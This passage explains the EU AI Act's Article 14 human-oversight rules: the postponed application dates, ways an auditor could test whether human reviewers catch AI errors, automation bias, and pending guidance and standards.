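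These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new dates in the official text on EUR-Lex are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given there are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

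Article 14 requires that effective oversight be possible, but it sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't explicitly require a test of whether reviewers notice errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could check compliance. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the reviewer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. The other is a test in which reviewers monitor the system for a set time and the auditor measures whether they detect its errors and override them correctly.

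The checklist takes little effort, but a company could tick every item while its reviewers caught almost nothing. The students in Skitka's flight simulation, for example, had been warned about their aid and still often followed it when it was wrong. Testing reviewers is more informative, but it takes time and expertise, the results may not apply to other settings, and the company may have to repeat the tests after each update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing reviewers when the checklist results are unclear.

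The law also puts the duty concerning automation bias mainly on the provider, who rarely controls the reviewer's workload or targets. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

Guidance may become more specific. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, lists "forced error" among awareness measures in its non-binding guide to Article 14. A European standard covering human oversight could matter more, because the Act presumes that systems meeting a published harmonised standard comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date, shows that by October 2026 only a standard on quality management had appeared and the one on oversight was still in development.
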